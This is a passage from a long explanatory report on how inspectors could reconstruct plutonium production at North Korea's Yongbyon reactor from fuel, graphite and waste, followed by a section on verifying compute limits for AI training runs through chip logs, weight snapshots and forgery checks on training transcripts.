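The IAEA saw the canning as another chance to examine the fuel, since workers had to handle every rod. It asked to measure the plutonium as the rods went into the cans. North Korea refused in January 1995, saying that such measurements belonged to the later accounting for its past plutonium production.

North Korea allowed only two checks. Inspectors and American staff could take a basic gamma reading to show that a rod had been in a reactor, and weigh it to show that it was uranium metal. The IAEA also sought permission to take detailed gamma spectra of individual rods, which distinguish the radiation of different isotopes, but North Korea did not allow it. Wolfsthal writes that these spectra would have helped establish how long the rods had been in the running reactor.

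Much of the evidence about timing was still there when the canning began. Based on their half-lives, about 17% of the cerium-144 and about half of the caesium-134 remained in April 1996. By January 1998, only about 3% of the cerium and just over a quarter of the caesium were left. The cerium signal would have been faint by then, particularly in fuel of low burn-up, but early measurements could have shown whether the pond contained two groups of rods with different histories. Measuring every rod would also have covered far more than the few hundred that the IAEA had wanted to select in 1994. But the measurements would not have shown where each rod had been in the reactor, so North Korea could still have blamed an uneven neutron flux for some of the differences between rods.

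The refusal also left the IAEA without a spectrum of each rod by which to recognise it again. If the inspectors ever had to leave, they could not later prove that the rods in the cans were the ones they had left there.

North Korea also refused to let the IAEA monitor the tanks of liquid waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory. This waste came from past reprocessing and was one of the few sources of evidence that did not depend on the fuel rods. The Agency wanted to install instruments to track the liquid's level and density. According to an IAEA official, seals and cameras were not enough because the tanks were connected to a complicated system of pipes that inspectors could not reach. North Korea said the valves were shut, but the Agency could not check this. Pumping liquid in or out would have changed the composition of the waste and made later samples misleading.

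GAO reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the tanks, but said nobody could know without the instruments. North Korea also refused to allow surface smears at the plant, having learned in 1992 how much they could reveal. The plant was idle but in working order. Its operators ran part of the separation equipment briefly each month and told inspectors they were maintaining it in case the Agreed Framework collapsed.

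### The older rods and the cost of waiting

By 1998 the IAEA was looking for other ways to learn the reactor's history. According to GAO, the Agency believed that certain rods discharged before 1994 might hold critical evidence. GAO does not explain why, but a possible reason, based on reactor physics, is that a rod removed in 1989 stopped gaining burn-up then. Its burn-up would therefore reflect only the reactor's first three years, the period outsiders knew least about. In the earlier invented example, a central rod removed after 400 full-power days would have had a burn-up of 320 MWd/t. With a reliable burn-up figure and the rod's position, inspectors could have worked out how much plutonium any missing fuel had contained.

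Alvarez reports seeing some 700 damaged rods in a dry pit under a thick concrete lid, in a room near the reactor. He concluded that the reactor had shut down several times in its early years because its fuel had failed. The rods he saw may have been some of those that interested the IAEA, but GAO does not give the location of those rods.

Alvarez's figure of 700 damaged rods is hard to reconcile with North Korea's declaration. According to May and colleagues, North Korea declared that it had removed about 100 rods and had already reprocessed most of them. If operators had removed and replaced 700 damaged rods before 1994, about 9% of the core would have been newer fuel for an innocent reason. Inspectors would have had to account for this before treating newer rods as a sign of diversion. At the burn-ups that analysts assume for 1989, the rods in the pit would have contained about a kilogram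 of plutonium. Alvarez published his account nearly nine years after the visit and gives the wrong day for the signing of the Agreed Framework, so the number needs confirmation from another source.

The IAEA had warned in September 1995 that delaying measurements of the older rods for several years would cause "limitations in accuracy", which it did not quantify. It also expected that having to open containers would add significantly to the cost. GAO judged in 1998 that the situation had become far worse, because no measurements were expected. As the short-lived isotopes disappeared, cutting up the aged and corroding rods would become the only way to work out their irradiation history.

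State Department officials were calmer. They stressed that the freeze was holding, and one senior official saw "no real problem" with its monitoring in the short term. They expected the prospect of a halt in reactor construction to make North Korea cooperate eventually. Their judgment was reasonable for future plutonium production but much weaker for the evidence of past production, which was deteriorating whether or not North Korea kept to the freeze.

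### The second loss

The Agreed Framework broke down before the IAEA could begin its verification. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and in November it took the first step to end the agreement by suspending fuel oil deliveries. North Korea announced in December that it would restart plutonium production. It removed the IAEA's seals from the reactor, the storage pond and the reprocessing plant, and by 26 December it had moved about 1,000 fresh rods to the reactor, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). It then ordered the last inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.

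In January 2003 Wolfsthal suggested that inspectors, if they returned quickly, could check the fuel by looking for disturbed silt on top of the cans, damaged bolts or missing argon, and by weighing the cans again. He thought certainty might never be possible because nobody had measured the rods in detail. He estimated that the North Koreans would need one to six months to open all the cans.

North Korea said at talks in Beijing in April 2003 that it was reprocessing the fuel. Alvarez reports that an American official told the New York Times that officials thought North Korea was bluffing. But the years in storage had made reprocessing easier. The physicist Frank von Hippel calculated that the rods had lost so much radioactivity that workers could move them by truck in barrels of water without receiving fatal doses.

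North Korea later said that it had finished reprocessing all the rods by the end of June 2003. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited Yongbyon in January 2004 and found the spent-fuel pond empty. The empty pond did not prove that North Korea had reprocessed every rod, but outside analysts generally accept that it reprocessed the fuel.

The table separates what had disappeared through decay from what disappeared through reprocessing. The percentages are calculated from the half-lives, with decay counted from the reactor's shutdown in spring 1994.

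| Evidence in the 1994 fuel | End of 2002 | After reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144 in each rod | Less than 0.1% left | Lost already through decay |
| Caesium-134 in each rod | About 5% left | Mixed into the waste |
| Burn-up of each rod, from caesium-137 and plutonium isotopes | Still measurable, though corrosion had damaged some rods | Averaged over whole batches of fuel |
| Total plutonium in the core | Still measurable | Estimable only from the separated metal and the losses in waste |
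| Match between the rods and the operators' position records | Possible only if the canning records identified the baskets | Impossible |

The 1994 discharge left the IAEA without independent knowledge of where each rod had been in the core, but the rods themselves survived. If the operators had replaced part of the core in 1989, the original and replacement rods would still have differed in 2002, and specialists could have looked for those differences by taking rods apart. Reprocessing ended that possibility by dissolving any original and replacement rods together. The plutonium and waste from a batch still indicate its average burn-up, but the same average can come from a uniform first core or from a mixture of original and replacement fuel.

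The campaign also threatened evidence outside the fuel. It produced new waste from a core containing 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, roughly twice the highest estimate for any earlier reprocessing. Wolfsthal had warned that if this waste went to the two suspected sites, it would dilute the old waste and make it much harder to interpret. The restarted reactor would also irradiate its graphite further, though some experts told him this would complicate the record without erasing it.

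## 1993 to 2026: other ways to reconstruct the reactor's history

By mid-2003, the fuel rods the IAEA had wanted to sample no longer existed. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013), a case study of North Korea, holds that gamma measurements of fuel from known core positions would have settled how much fuel left the reactor in 1989. Nothing still at Yongbyon can show this as directly, but the neutrons that made the plutonium also changed the reactor's graphite, and each reprocessing campaign left waste. Reconstructing a facility's past production from physical traces like these is called nuclear archaeology. Researchers have so far tried it for Yongbyon only in computer simulations.

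### Why the graphite keeps a trace

*Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter, 1993), published a year before the unloading, proposed reconstructing a reactor's history from its structure and gave North Korea as a case where this might help. Fetter, who worked on public policy at the University of Maryland, wrote that a country that had secretly separated plutonium could invent an operating history in which its reactor reached its present state without refuelling. Inspectors could search the records for contradictions, but people who knew the plant well could write a consistent false history and alter computer files without leaving a trace. Fetter therefore looked for evidence in the parts of a reactor that remain after the fuel is removed.

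The largest such part in a gas-graphite reactor is the graphite. Operators replace the fuel every few years, but the graphite blocks normally stay for the reactor's whole life. The blocks contain traces of other elements, and neutrons turn some of these atoms into different isotopes. The amount of change at any spot depends on the neutron fluence there, which is the neutron flux added up over time. The same neutrons make plutonium in the fuel nearby, so the fluence indicates how much plutonium formed in all the fuel that ever stood beside that spot.

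Fetter's first version relied on counting radioactive atoms that neutrons create from the impurities. He wanted isotopes with half-lives of at least 100 years, so that the count would not depend on when the reactor had run. They also had to be rare in nature, unable to escape as gas and absent from the debris of leaking fuel. Ten isotopes met all these conditions, and Fetter preferred calcium-41 and nickel-59. Carbon-14 is less useful because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well as from the graphite's own carbon. Eight parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as the carbon does, and the nitrogen content varies during a reactor's life.

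Fetter expected the graphite method to estimate past plutonium production to within about 10%. Instruments could measure the isotopes to within a few percent, but inspectors would know the reactor's design and operation less precisely, and their computer model would add its own errors. Graphite also can't show whether the operators used some of the neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons. Fetter considered this a problem mainly for heavy-water reactors.

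### From one grain of boron to a lifetime total

In the early 1990s, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed the idea into a practical technique called the graphite isotope ratio method, which compares two isotopes of the same element. Nobody knows exactly how much calcium or boron a given block originally contained, but the starting ratio is known because each natural element has nearly the same isotopic mix everywhere.

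Kang (2011), in *Using the Graphite Isotope Ratio Method to Verify the DPRK’s Plutonium-Production Declaration*, set out how inspectors could apply the method at Yongbyon:

1. They choose an impurity that suits the reactor's exposure. For a lightly used reactor this is boron. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and boron-11 hardly does, so boron-10 gradually disappears.
2. They cut plugs of graphite, about 1 centimetre wide and 2 long, from many places in the reactor, and measure the ratio in each with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass.
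3. A computer model converts each ratio into the amount of plutonium that the fuel beside that spot has made since the reactor started.
4. They fit a three-dimensional map to these local values and add up the plutonium over the whole reactor.

The map matters because neutron exposure varies widely within a reactor. In one channel of the reactor that Kang used for his demonstration, neutrons had consumed about 80% of the boron-10 at the top and bottom, and almost 99% in the middle. An inspector who relied on a single plug from the wrong height would badly misjudge the total.

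Each equal dose of neutrons removes the same fraction of the remaining boron-10. The ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 therefore grows exponentially, and its logarithm rises in step with the fluence. A fitted formula for Yongbyon comes from de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*:

plutonium (kg) = 31.96 × ln(R) − 44.97

R is the average ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 in the graphite, and ln is the natural logarithm. For natural boron, which has a ratio of about 4, the formula gives roughly zero. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 22 kilograms to the plutonium estimate.

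### How accurate the method is

PNNL tested the method on the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for American weapons, and on graphite from Trawsfynydd, a British gas-graphite power station. Kang describes the Hanford results as accurate, and de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt call the British trial a success, but neither study reports the size of the error. PNNL staff have continued to promote the work. Wood, Reid and colleagues argued in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (2014) for a programme to resolve uncertainties about the production and use of weapons material.

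Kang reported an error of 1.1% for Yongbyon, measured against another computer model. An expert at a South Korean research institute had simulated the reactor in detail and calculated both its lifetime plutonium total, 42.39 kilograms, and the boron ratios that inspectors would find. Kang then tested whether a much simpler model and a fitted map could recover that total. Assuming samples from 200 places in one quarter of the reactor, he estimated 42.84 kilograms. The result supports the third and fourth steps, but the test could not reveal mistakes that both models shared, or problems with taking and measuring real graphite.

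His simulation also assumed a symmetrical reactor with every control rod withdrawn. Inspectors would have to take samples from all four quarters to allow for North Korea's claim that one side of the core had received a weaker flux in the early years. Graphite from both sides would also let them check North Korea's explanation without relying on the operators' records.

The choice of element makes a large difference. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt calculated how an error in the measured ratio would affect a total of 77 kilograms:

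| Isotopes compared | Error in the total if the ratio is 0.5% off | Error in the total if the ratio is 2% off |
|---|---|---|
| Boron-11 and boron-10 | 0.3 kg | 0.9 kg |
| Dysprosium-163 and dysprosium-164 | 0.6 kg | 1.6 kg |
| Samarium-147 and samarium-148 | 2.9 kg | 11 kg |

They assumed that North Korea needs 5 kilograms of plutonium or less for a weapon, so a poor samarium measurement could miss two weapons' worth, while a boron measurement would miss only a small fraction of one. These figures exclude uncertainty about the reactor itself, which Fetter thought would be the main source of error.

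### Newer estimates of what the reactor made

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt also estimated how much plutonium North Korea had produced by 2020, using ONIX, an open-source program that calculates how fuel changes in a reactor. If the first core stayed in place until 1994, it contained 27.6 ± 1.8 kilograms. Four later campaigns, two between 2003 and 2007 and two between 2013 and 2018, each added 12 to 13 kilograms, for a total of 77.0 ± 9.9 kilograms. They subtracted 10% for losses in reprocessing, then another 10% for losses in making metal, and 22 kilograms for four nuclear tests, which left a stockpile of 40.4 ± 8.0 kilograms. If the operators had replaced the whole core in 1989, the stockpile would be 45.7 ± 9.5 kilograms.

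The small range for the first core does not mean that anyone has learned more about the reactor's early years. For that period, the calculation used an average burn-up of 500 to 700 MWd/t from a book Albright co-edited in 2000. ONIX improved the conversion from burn-up to plutonium but could not improve the burn-up estimate. By Albright's formula, 50 tonnes of fuel with that range of burn-up would contain roughly 22 to 32 kilograms of plutonium, so ± 1.8 seems too narrow. For the later campaigns, the low end of the range assumes the reactor produced 20 megawatts at a capacity factor of 70%, and the high end assumes 25 megawatts at 80%.

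Their two stockpile figures differ by 5.3 kilograms, or about 6.5 kilograms before losses. This is the extra plutonium that a full fuel change in 1989 would have produced. It is less than the roughly 8 kilograms in the fuel it would have removed, because the replacement core would have had less time to build up plutonium before 1994. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either stockpile estimate, so estimates of this kind cannot show which history is true.

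North Korea gave its own plutonium figure in June 2008, during the six-party talks on its nuclear programme, but Kang cites two conflicting press accounts of it. In one, North Korea said it possessed 37 kilograms of plutonium. In the other, it said it had extracted 30.8 kilograms and used 2 in its first nuclear test. By then the operators had reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994 and the fuel from the campaign that ended in 2005. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that those two cores would have yielded about 36 kilograms after reprocessing, or about 42 with a fuel change in 1989. The 37-kilogram figure fits North Korea's account that the reactor used a single core until 1994, while 30.8 kilograms is too low for either history. The match proves little because the declaration is itself in dispute, but analysis of the reactor's graphite could test such a figure.

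### One core or two

Graphite measurements alone would not have shown how much fuel the operators replaced during the 1989 shutdown. In the earlier hypothetical example, the reactor ran for 400 full-power days before the shutdown and 752 after it. The graphite received 1,152 full-power days' worth of neutrons whether the operators replaced all the fuel in between or none of it, so its boron ratio would be the same in both cases.

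The number of cores also affects how much plutonium a given neutron total implies. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium splits, so two short irradiations leave more plutonium than one long irradiation with the same total burn-up. Kang treated all operation up to 2007 as a single burn-up of 1,100 MWd/t, which implies about 0.77 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's figures for the separate campaigns after 2003 imply about 0.91 grams. Inspectors would therefore need some idea of the refuelling history to get an accurate plutonium total from the graphite.

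Together with the fuel, though, the graphite could have given a rough answer at any time between the unloading and early 2003. Measurements of the graphite would have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made since 1986, and measurements of the rods would have shown how much was in the pond. If North Korea's account was true, both totals would have been about 28 kilograms. If the operators had replaced the whole core in 1989, the graphite would have indicated about 34 kilograms and the rods would have held about 26. With Fetter's error of 10%, the graphite total would have been uncertain by 3 or 4 kilograms, less than half the 8-kilogram gap. Replacement of only half the core would have been much harder to detect, because the gap would have been about as large as the error.

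This comparison did not require knowing where any rod had been. The IAEA was right that it could not recover the sample it wanted, but in June 1994 the reactor's history could still be recovered. The remaining obstacle was access, because North Korea refused to let inspectors measure the plutonium in the rods. Blix (1996) reported to the United Nations that talks had made no progress on preserving the information needed to check the initial report.

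When the reactor restarted in February 2003, it began to obscure the trace left by its earlier operation. The table shows the results of applying the boron formula to de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's production estimates. It is only an illustration, because they fitted the formula to a history with one core before 1994.

| End of | Plutonium made if the first core stayed until 1994 | Boron ratio | Plutonium made if operators replaced it all in 1989 | Boron ratio |
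|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 28 kg | 10 | 34 kg | 12 |
| 2007 | 53 kg | 21 | 59 kg | 26 |
| 2018 | 77 kg | 45 | 84 kg | 56 |

A laboratory could easily distinguish a ratio of 45 from one of 56, but the result would be hard to interpret. To find out how much plutonium the reactor made before 1994, inspectors must subtract everything it made afterwards, which outsiders estimate at about 50 kilograms by 2018, give or take 8. A ratio of 56 might mean a fuel change in 1989, or that the reactor ran somewhat harder than expected in the later campaigns. Fetter's 10% error was about 3 kilograms on the 1994 total and is about 8 on the 2018 total, while the amount in dispute has stayed the same.

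In June 2008, North Korea demolished the reactor's cooling tower as a gesture of goodwill. Analysts had used steam from the tower to track the reactor's power, so outsiders also lost one way of following its later output.

All of this assumes that the original graphite is still in place. If North Korea had replaced the blocks, for example before the campaign of 2016, a sample would show only what had happened since. Kang's description of the reactor lists 300 tonnes of graphite around the fuel and another 300 in the surrounding reflector. Replacing even the first 300 would be a large and highly radioactive job. The replacement would still be hard to hide from an inspector who took samples, because the blocks' neutron exposure would be too low for a reactor that started in 1986.

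### What mixed waste could show

Reprocessing waste contains information that graphite lacks, because it comes from particular loads of fuel. If North Korea reprocessed an extra core after 1989, the waste from it should still exist, but waste from later cores may have gone into the same tank.

Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, tried to separate simulated mixtures of waste from two reactor cycles. They could in principle recover each cycle's average burn-up and cooling time, the time since the fuel left the reactor. The method sometimes failed at burn-ups below about 3,000 MWd/t, and every core from Yongbyon has had a burn-up far below that level.

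In a 2025 study, Jung and colleagues applied the method to this harder case by simulating one tank containing the waste from every core that left the reactor up to 2018. In one history, the first core stayed in place until 1994, which gives five batches of waste. In the other, the operators replaced the whole core in 1989, which gives six. Nothing in the tank identifies the separate batches, so the researchers had to work backwards from the mixture.

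They used eight ratios of isotopes, all from barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium. An algorithm chose them as the most sensitive to burn-up and cooling time in lightly irradiated fuel. For any proposed history, a reactor model calculates how much of each isotope every batch contributed. The predicted ratio of isotopes j and k is then

ratio = (isotope j added up over all batches) ÷ (isotope k added up over all batches)

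The researchers compared these predictions with the simulated measurements using Bayesian inference. This begins with a prior, the range of values that seems possible for each unknown before anyone measures the waste. The computer tries many combinations of values within those ranges and gives more weight to combinations whose predicted ratios match the measured ones. The weighted result is the posterior:

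posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The likelihood describes how well a combination fits the measurements. It depends on how much error the researchers allow. They assumed 5% for each ratio to cover error from both the instruments and the reactor model, but did not derive this figure from real measurements.

### What the simulations found

The first test used priors based on what outsiders already believe about each campaign, and the waste added little to them. The probability distribution for the burn-up of the 1986–1994 core had a clear peak near the true value, because that core's burn-up was more than twice that of any other. The distribution for the most recent batch had a small one. For the other batches, almost every value in the prior range remained about as likely as before.

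When the researchers allowed much wider ranges, the burn-up estimates for all five batches peaked near the true values. They concluded that the method responds to burn-up, and that the flat results in the first test mean the waste is consistent with what inspectors already believed. This conclusion is reasonable, but it also means the measurements cannot improve on today's estimates for most of the campaigns.

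Another test ran the method with burn-up ranges that were too high to include the true values. The results clustered at the lower limit, which would warn inspectors that the declared burn-ups were too high. A country hiding plutonium would more likely declare burn-ups that were too low. The results should then cluster at the upper limit, but the published test did not cover that case.

None of the tests recovered the cooling times, so the waste could suggest that an additional core had existed but could not be used to date it to 1989.

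To choose between the two histories, the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores a model by how well it predicts each measured ratio from the others. They simulated waste for both histories and tried a five-batch and a six-batch model on each. The method correctly ranked the five-batch model higher when the simulated reactor had kept its first core until 1994, and the six-batch model higher when the operators had replaced the core in 1989.

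They then estimated the plutonium produced over the reactor's whole life, weighting each model based on its score. The prior estimate was 81 ± 3 kilograms. The analysis moved it to 79 ± 2 when the simulated reactor had kept its first core, and to 83 ± 3 when it had not. Both shifts are in the right direction, but the results differ by only 4 kilograms and their ranges overlap, so the ranking of the models is more useful evidence about 1989.

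### How far to trust the waste study

The method gave the correct answer in both simulated cases, which is a promising start, and Jung and colleagues call for tests on waste from reactors with known histories. Each batch has two unknowns, its burn-up and its cooling time, so the five-batch model has ten unknowns and the six-batch model has twelve. Eight ratios alone cannot determine that many values. Much of the answer therefore has to come from the priors, which for Yongbyon rest on the same uncertain estimates of reactor power as the other reconstructions.

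An extra core from 1989 would also make up only a small part of the mixture. At the burn-ups in the study, it produces about 10% of the energy in the six-batch history, and so roughly 10% of the fission products. The assumed error on each ratio is 5%. If real measurements or reactor models had much larger errors, the extra batch could be undetectable.

The reactor model is also simple. It represents the core as one fuel channel repeated infinitely, so all the fuel has the same burn-up. In the real reactor, burn-up varied with a rod's position. The amounts of many isotopes do not rise in proportion to burn-up, so a mixture of heavily and lightly irradiated rods can have different isotope ratios from uniform fuel with the same average burn-up.

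The most important omission is a partial discharge. Jung and colleagues compared a full change of fuel in 1989 with no change, but with only one unloading machine, the operators may have had time to replace only part of the core. The study's equations give every batch the same weight because every core has the same amount of fuel. A partial change would add another unknown, the size of the 1989 batch, and would leave fuel of two ages in the core that came out in 1994. The waste from half a core would also leave a fainter trace than the one the researchers looked for. They say they could adapt the model to partial discharges, but they have not yet shown that it would still give the right answer.

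The simulation also assumes that all the waste is in one tank. If the waste from an extra core went to the undeclared sites that North Korea refused to open in 1992, a sample from the main tank would contain five batches, and the analysis would wrongly support North Korea's account. Open sources cannot establish how much liquid and solid waste reprocessing has left, what it contains or how North Korea stores it now, according to *Nuclear Safety Under Strain* (2026), by Shin, Bergner and colleagues for Open Nuclear Network, a research group in Vienna.

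Combining the two methods would reduce this problem. Jung and colleagues recommend using graphite as an independent check on the waste. If the graphite showed that the reactor had made much more plutonium than the waste in the tank could account for, inspectors would have reason to look for waste elsewhere. If North Korea stored the early waste separately, finding it would help a great deal because inspectors would not need to separate it from the waste of later cores.

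Antineutrinos might help inspectors find the reprocessing waste. Radioactive waste emits these particles as it decays, and they pass through soil and concrete almost unhindered. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) describes how a detector might find the waste from one complete Yongbyon core, containing about 8 kilograms of plutonium before reprocessing. At 25 metres, this would take 1 to 2 ton-years, which means a one-ton detector running for one or two years. At 100 metres, it would take 50 to 200 ton-years. Distance alone would raise the requirement 16 times, to between 16 and 32 ton-years. The rest of the increase comes from antineutrinos produced by the operating reactor nearby.

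Such a detector could help answer the IAEA's long-standing question of whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium, without excavating a building. It would not show when the fuel had left the reactor, and North Korea would have to let foreigners run the detector beside a site that it has kept closed since 1992.

### Access and the reactor in 2026

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon for a time after 2002, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. According to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, an IAEA report of 28 August 2026 relied on satellite images and open sources, including photographs from North Korean state media. Later that year, The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* reported that the IAEA still had no access to Yongbyon or any other site in the country.

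The reactor is probably running. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board of Governors on 18 November 2026 that there were signs the reactor was still operating and that it was in its seventh cycle, according to *МААЕ* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Reuters. UN News (2025) reported that it had already reached that cycle by June 2025. In April 2026 Grossi spoke of a "rapid increase" in the reactor's operations and of more activity at the reprocessing plant, according to Euronews (2026).

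The 2025 waste study covers the period up to 2018, which includes five cores if the first stayed in the reactor until 1994. If the IAEA counts the eight years since then as one cycle, the operators have discharged a sixth core and are now irradiating a seventh. At the burn-ups of the earlier campaigns, each of these two cores adds about 12 kilograms to the plutonium that inspectors would have to subtract from a graphite-based estimate of total production. Once North Korea has reprocessed both and added their waste to the tank holding the earlier waste, a core unloaded in 1989 would account for less than 8% of the fission products there.

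Inspectors would also have to stop the reactor to take graphite from its channels, so they would need North Korea's cooperation even to begin. With verified operating records for the campaigns since 2003, they could subtract the later production accurately and learn much more from the samples. Shin and colleagues found that North Korean staff kept operating records during the periods when foreigners worked at Yongbyon. Shin and colleagues also recommend preserving what former inspectors know about the site while they can still be asked.

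## 2023 to 2026: what records could show about past AI training

Inspectors checking a claim about past AI training would face a problem the IAEA had at Yongbyon, where the same total could fit different histories. Developers train an AI model on thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers measure this computing work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An agreement might limit the compute a developer could use for any one training run. To check whether a developer had kept to the limit, inspectors would need records linking compute to particular runs.

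### One large run or ten small ones

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP a second. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses this figure for Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose also that the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in 90 days the chips perform:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

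If the agreement limits each run to 10^25 FLOP, this total could come from one run at three times the limit or from ten permitted runs of 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP each, so even an exact total would not show whether any run broke the limit.

The total computation would also be uncertain. A chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed that it achieves, can be anything from below 1% to around 90%, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at the RAND research organisation and elsewhere. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the number of days would have to allow for anything from about 8 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. At any utilisation above 13%, the developer could have broken the limit with a single run.

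Ten permitted runs could take place side by side, with 1,000 chips each for the full 90 days, or one after another, with all 10,000 chips for nine days each. The second arrangement looks much more like one long run, and it is one if each run starts from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit pointed out that a developer might cheat in this way.

### The records and who holds them

Several kinds of record could help to reconstruct what the chips did.

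| Record | Who would normally hold it | How long it lasts | What it shows alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The chips' owner, with sales records at the makers and sellers | Potentially as long as the chips | The most compute the owner could have used |
| Job logs, listing which programs ran on which chips and when | The data centre's operator, which may be a cloud company | As long as the operator chooses | The number, size and length of the jobs, if the logs are honest |
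| Weight snapshots, copies of a model's weights at one moment in training | The developer | As long as the developer chooses, though each may take up terabytes | The state of a model at that moment |
| Training data and code | The developer | As long as the developer chooses | What the developer claims to have done |
| Power records | The operator, with cruder totals at the electricity supplier | Nothing remains unless a meter saves the readings | When the chips were busy, and possibly with what kind of work |
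| Network records | The operator | Nothing remains unless a device saves the traffic | Which chips exchanged data |

Laws and contracts can set how long training records must be kept, but otherwise the holder decides. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note that developers routinely save snapshots during large runs, but they do not say how long developers keep them. Snapshots are most useful for distinguishing one training run from ten, but they take up a lot of storage, which gives developers an ordinary reason to delete them.

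In the example, the inventory and the power records would narrow down the total. Network records could identify ten simultaneous runs, because each group of 1,000 chips would exchange training data only within the group, but they would not distinguish ten successive runs from one long run. Even if the job logs listed ten jobs, they might not show which happened, because operators also restart a single long run many times after faults.

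The snapshots could show whether the ten jobs were ten separate training runs, each starting from fresh random weights, or a single run in which each job after the first started from the previous job's final weights. Inspectors would still have to establish that the snapshots came from those chips at those times, and that the declared training had produced them.

### Shavit's scheme of logged snapshots

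In 2023, Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a system that would connect snapshots to chips. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. A developer can therefore give inspectors the hash and keep the file secret. This is called a cryptographic commitment because the developer cannot later substitute a different file without the inspectors noticing.

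The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses it and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The chip also calculates a hash of those weights and either keeps it where the developer cannot change it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the settings and a series of weight snapshots. It gives the inspectors hashes of these files.
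3. The inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the logged hashes.
4. The developer matches each logged hash to a transcript. On an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, the inspectors take pairs of successive snapshots, repeat the training between them and see whether they get approximately the second snapshot from the first.
5. If the transcript passes, the inspectors use it to work out the compute and check the run against the rules.

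A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds only a fragment of the weights. Even a fragment contains at least millions of numbers, and a different training history is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. Each chip logs its weights at random times, which stops the developer from loading innocuous weights into memory just before.

The inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating hash, the number of chips they must examine to find one with probability p is:

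n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Hashes logged before a run reaches the limit don't prove that it broke the limit, so Shavit's calculation covers runs of at least twice the limit. In the example, the second 10^25 FLOP would require at least 1,290 of the 10,000 chips, running at full speed for 90 days. Suppose each chip logs a hash every ten days on average and inspectors visit every 30 days. A chip used in the run then has a 95% chance of holding a hash from the latest 30 days, which makes q about 0.12. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine about 18 chips over the 90 days, or six per visit.

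Shavit did the same calculation for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors. He compared this with the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

He proposed two rules against false histories. Every run would have to start from random weights that a public formula generates from a short number called a seed. Inspectors could regenerate these weights, so a developer could not present a continuation of an earlier run as a new one. The developer would also have to log a hash of its data and settings before training began. It could not design a false history to fit a snapshot that did not exist when the hash was logged.

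Shavit offered this as an outline with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. A developer with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its protections, so inspectors would have to look for physical damage. They would also need a registry of chips from the factory onwards, or the developer could train on chips they did not know about. The hardest problem was forgery, since nobody had a method of checking transcripts that was both efficient and provably reliable.

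### Testing a training history for forgery

Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues worked on forgery, asking how a developer could prove which data had produced a given set of weights. They combined existing checks with two new ones.

The first new check ties the seed to the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, s is a random number that the developer chooses, and ∘ joins the codes end to end. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. If the developer later changes a single character in the data, the formula gives a completely different order, which will not match the saved snapshots. The developer would have to guess and check to find false data that did match, which is impractical for a large data set.

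The second check uses memorisation. A model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicts that text. Models predict text from their recent training slightly better than comparable new text, so the degree of memorisation is:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

Choi and colleagues found that a model's memorisation of a batch of data is usually strongest in the snapshot saved right after it trained on that batch, and then fades. Inspectors can therefore test whether each snapshot shows signs of memorising the data that the developer says came just before it. When run on 1% of the data, the new checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

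A model's memorisation of its training data fades, like the cerium-144 in the Yongbyon fuel, but it does so as training continues and not simply with time. An archived snapshot of the model therefore keeps its evidence for as long as the file survives.

Choi and colleagues tried the checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and on published snapshots of three models with up to a billion. They simulated four kinds of false transcript:

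- **Joining two runs.** The transcript switched from one run to another partway through. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and later snapshots showed no memorisation of the data from before it.
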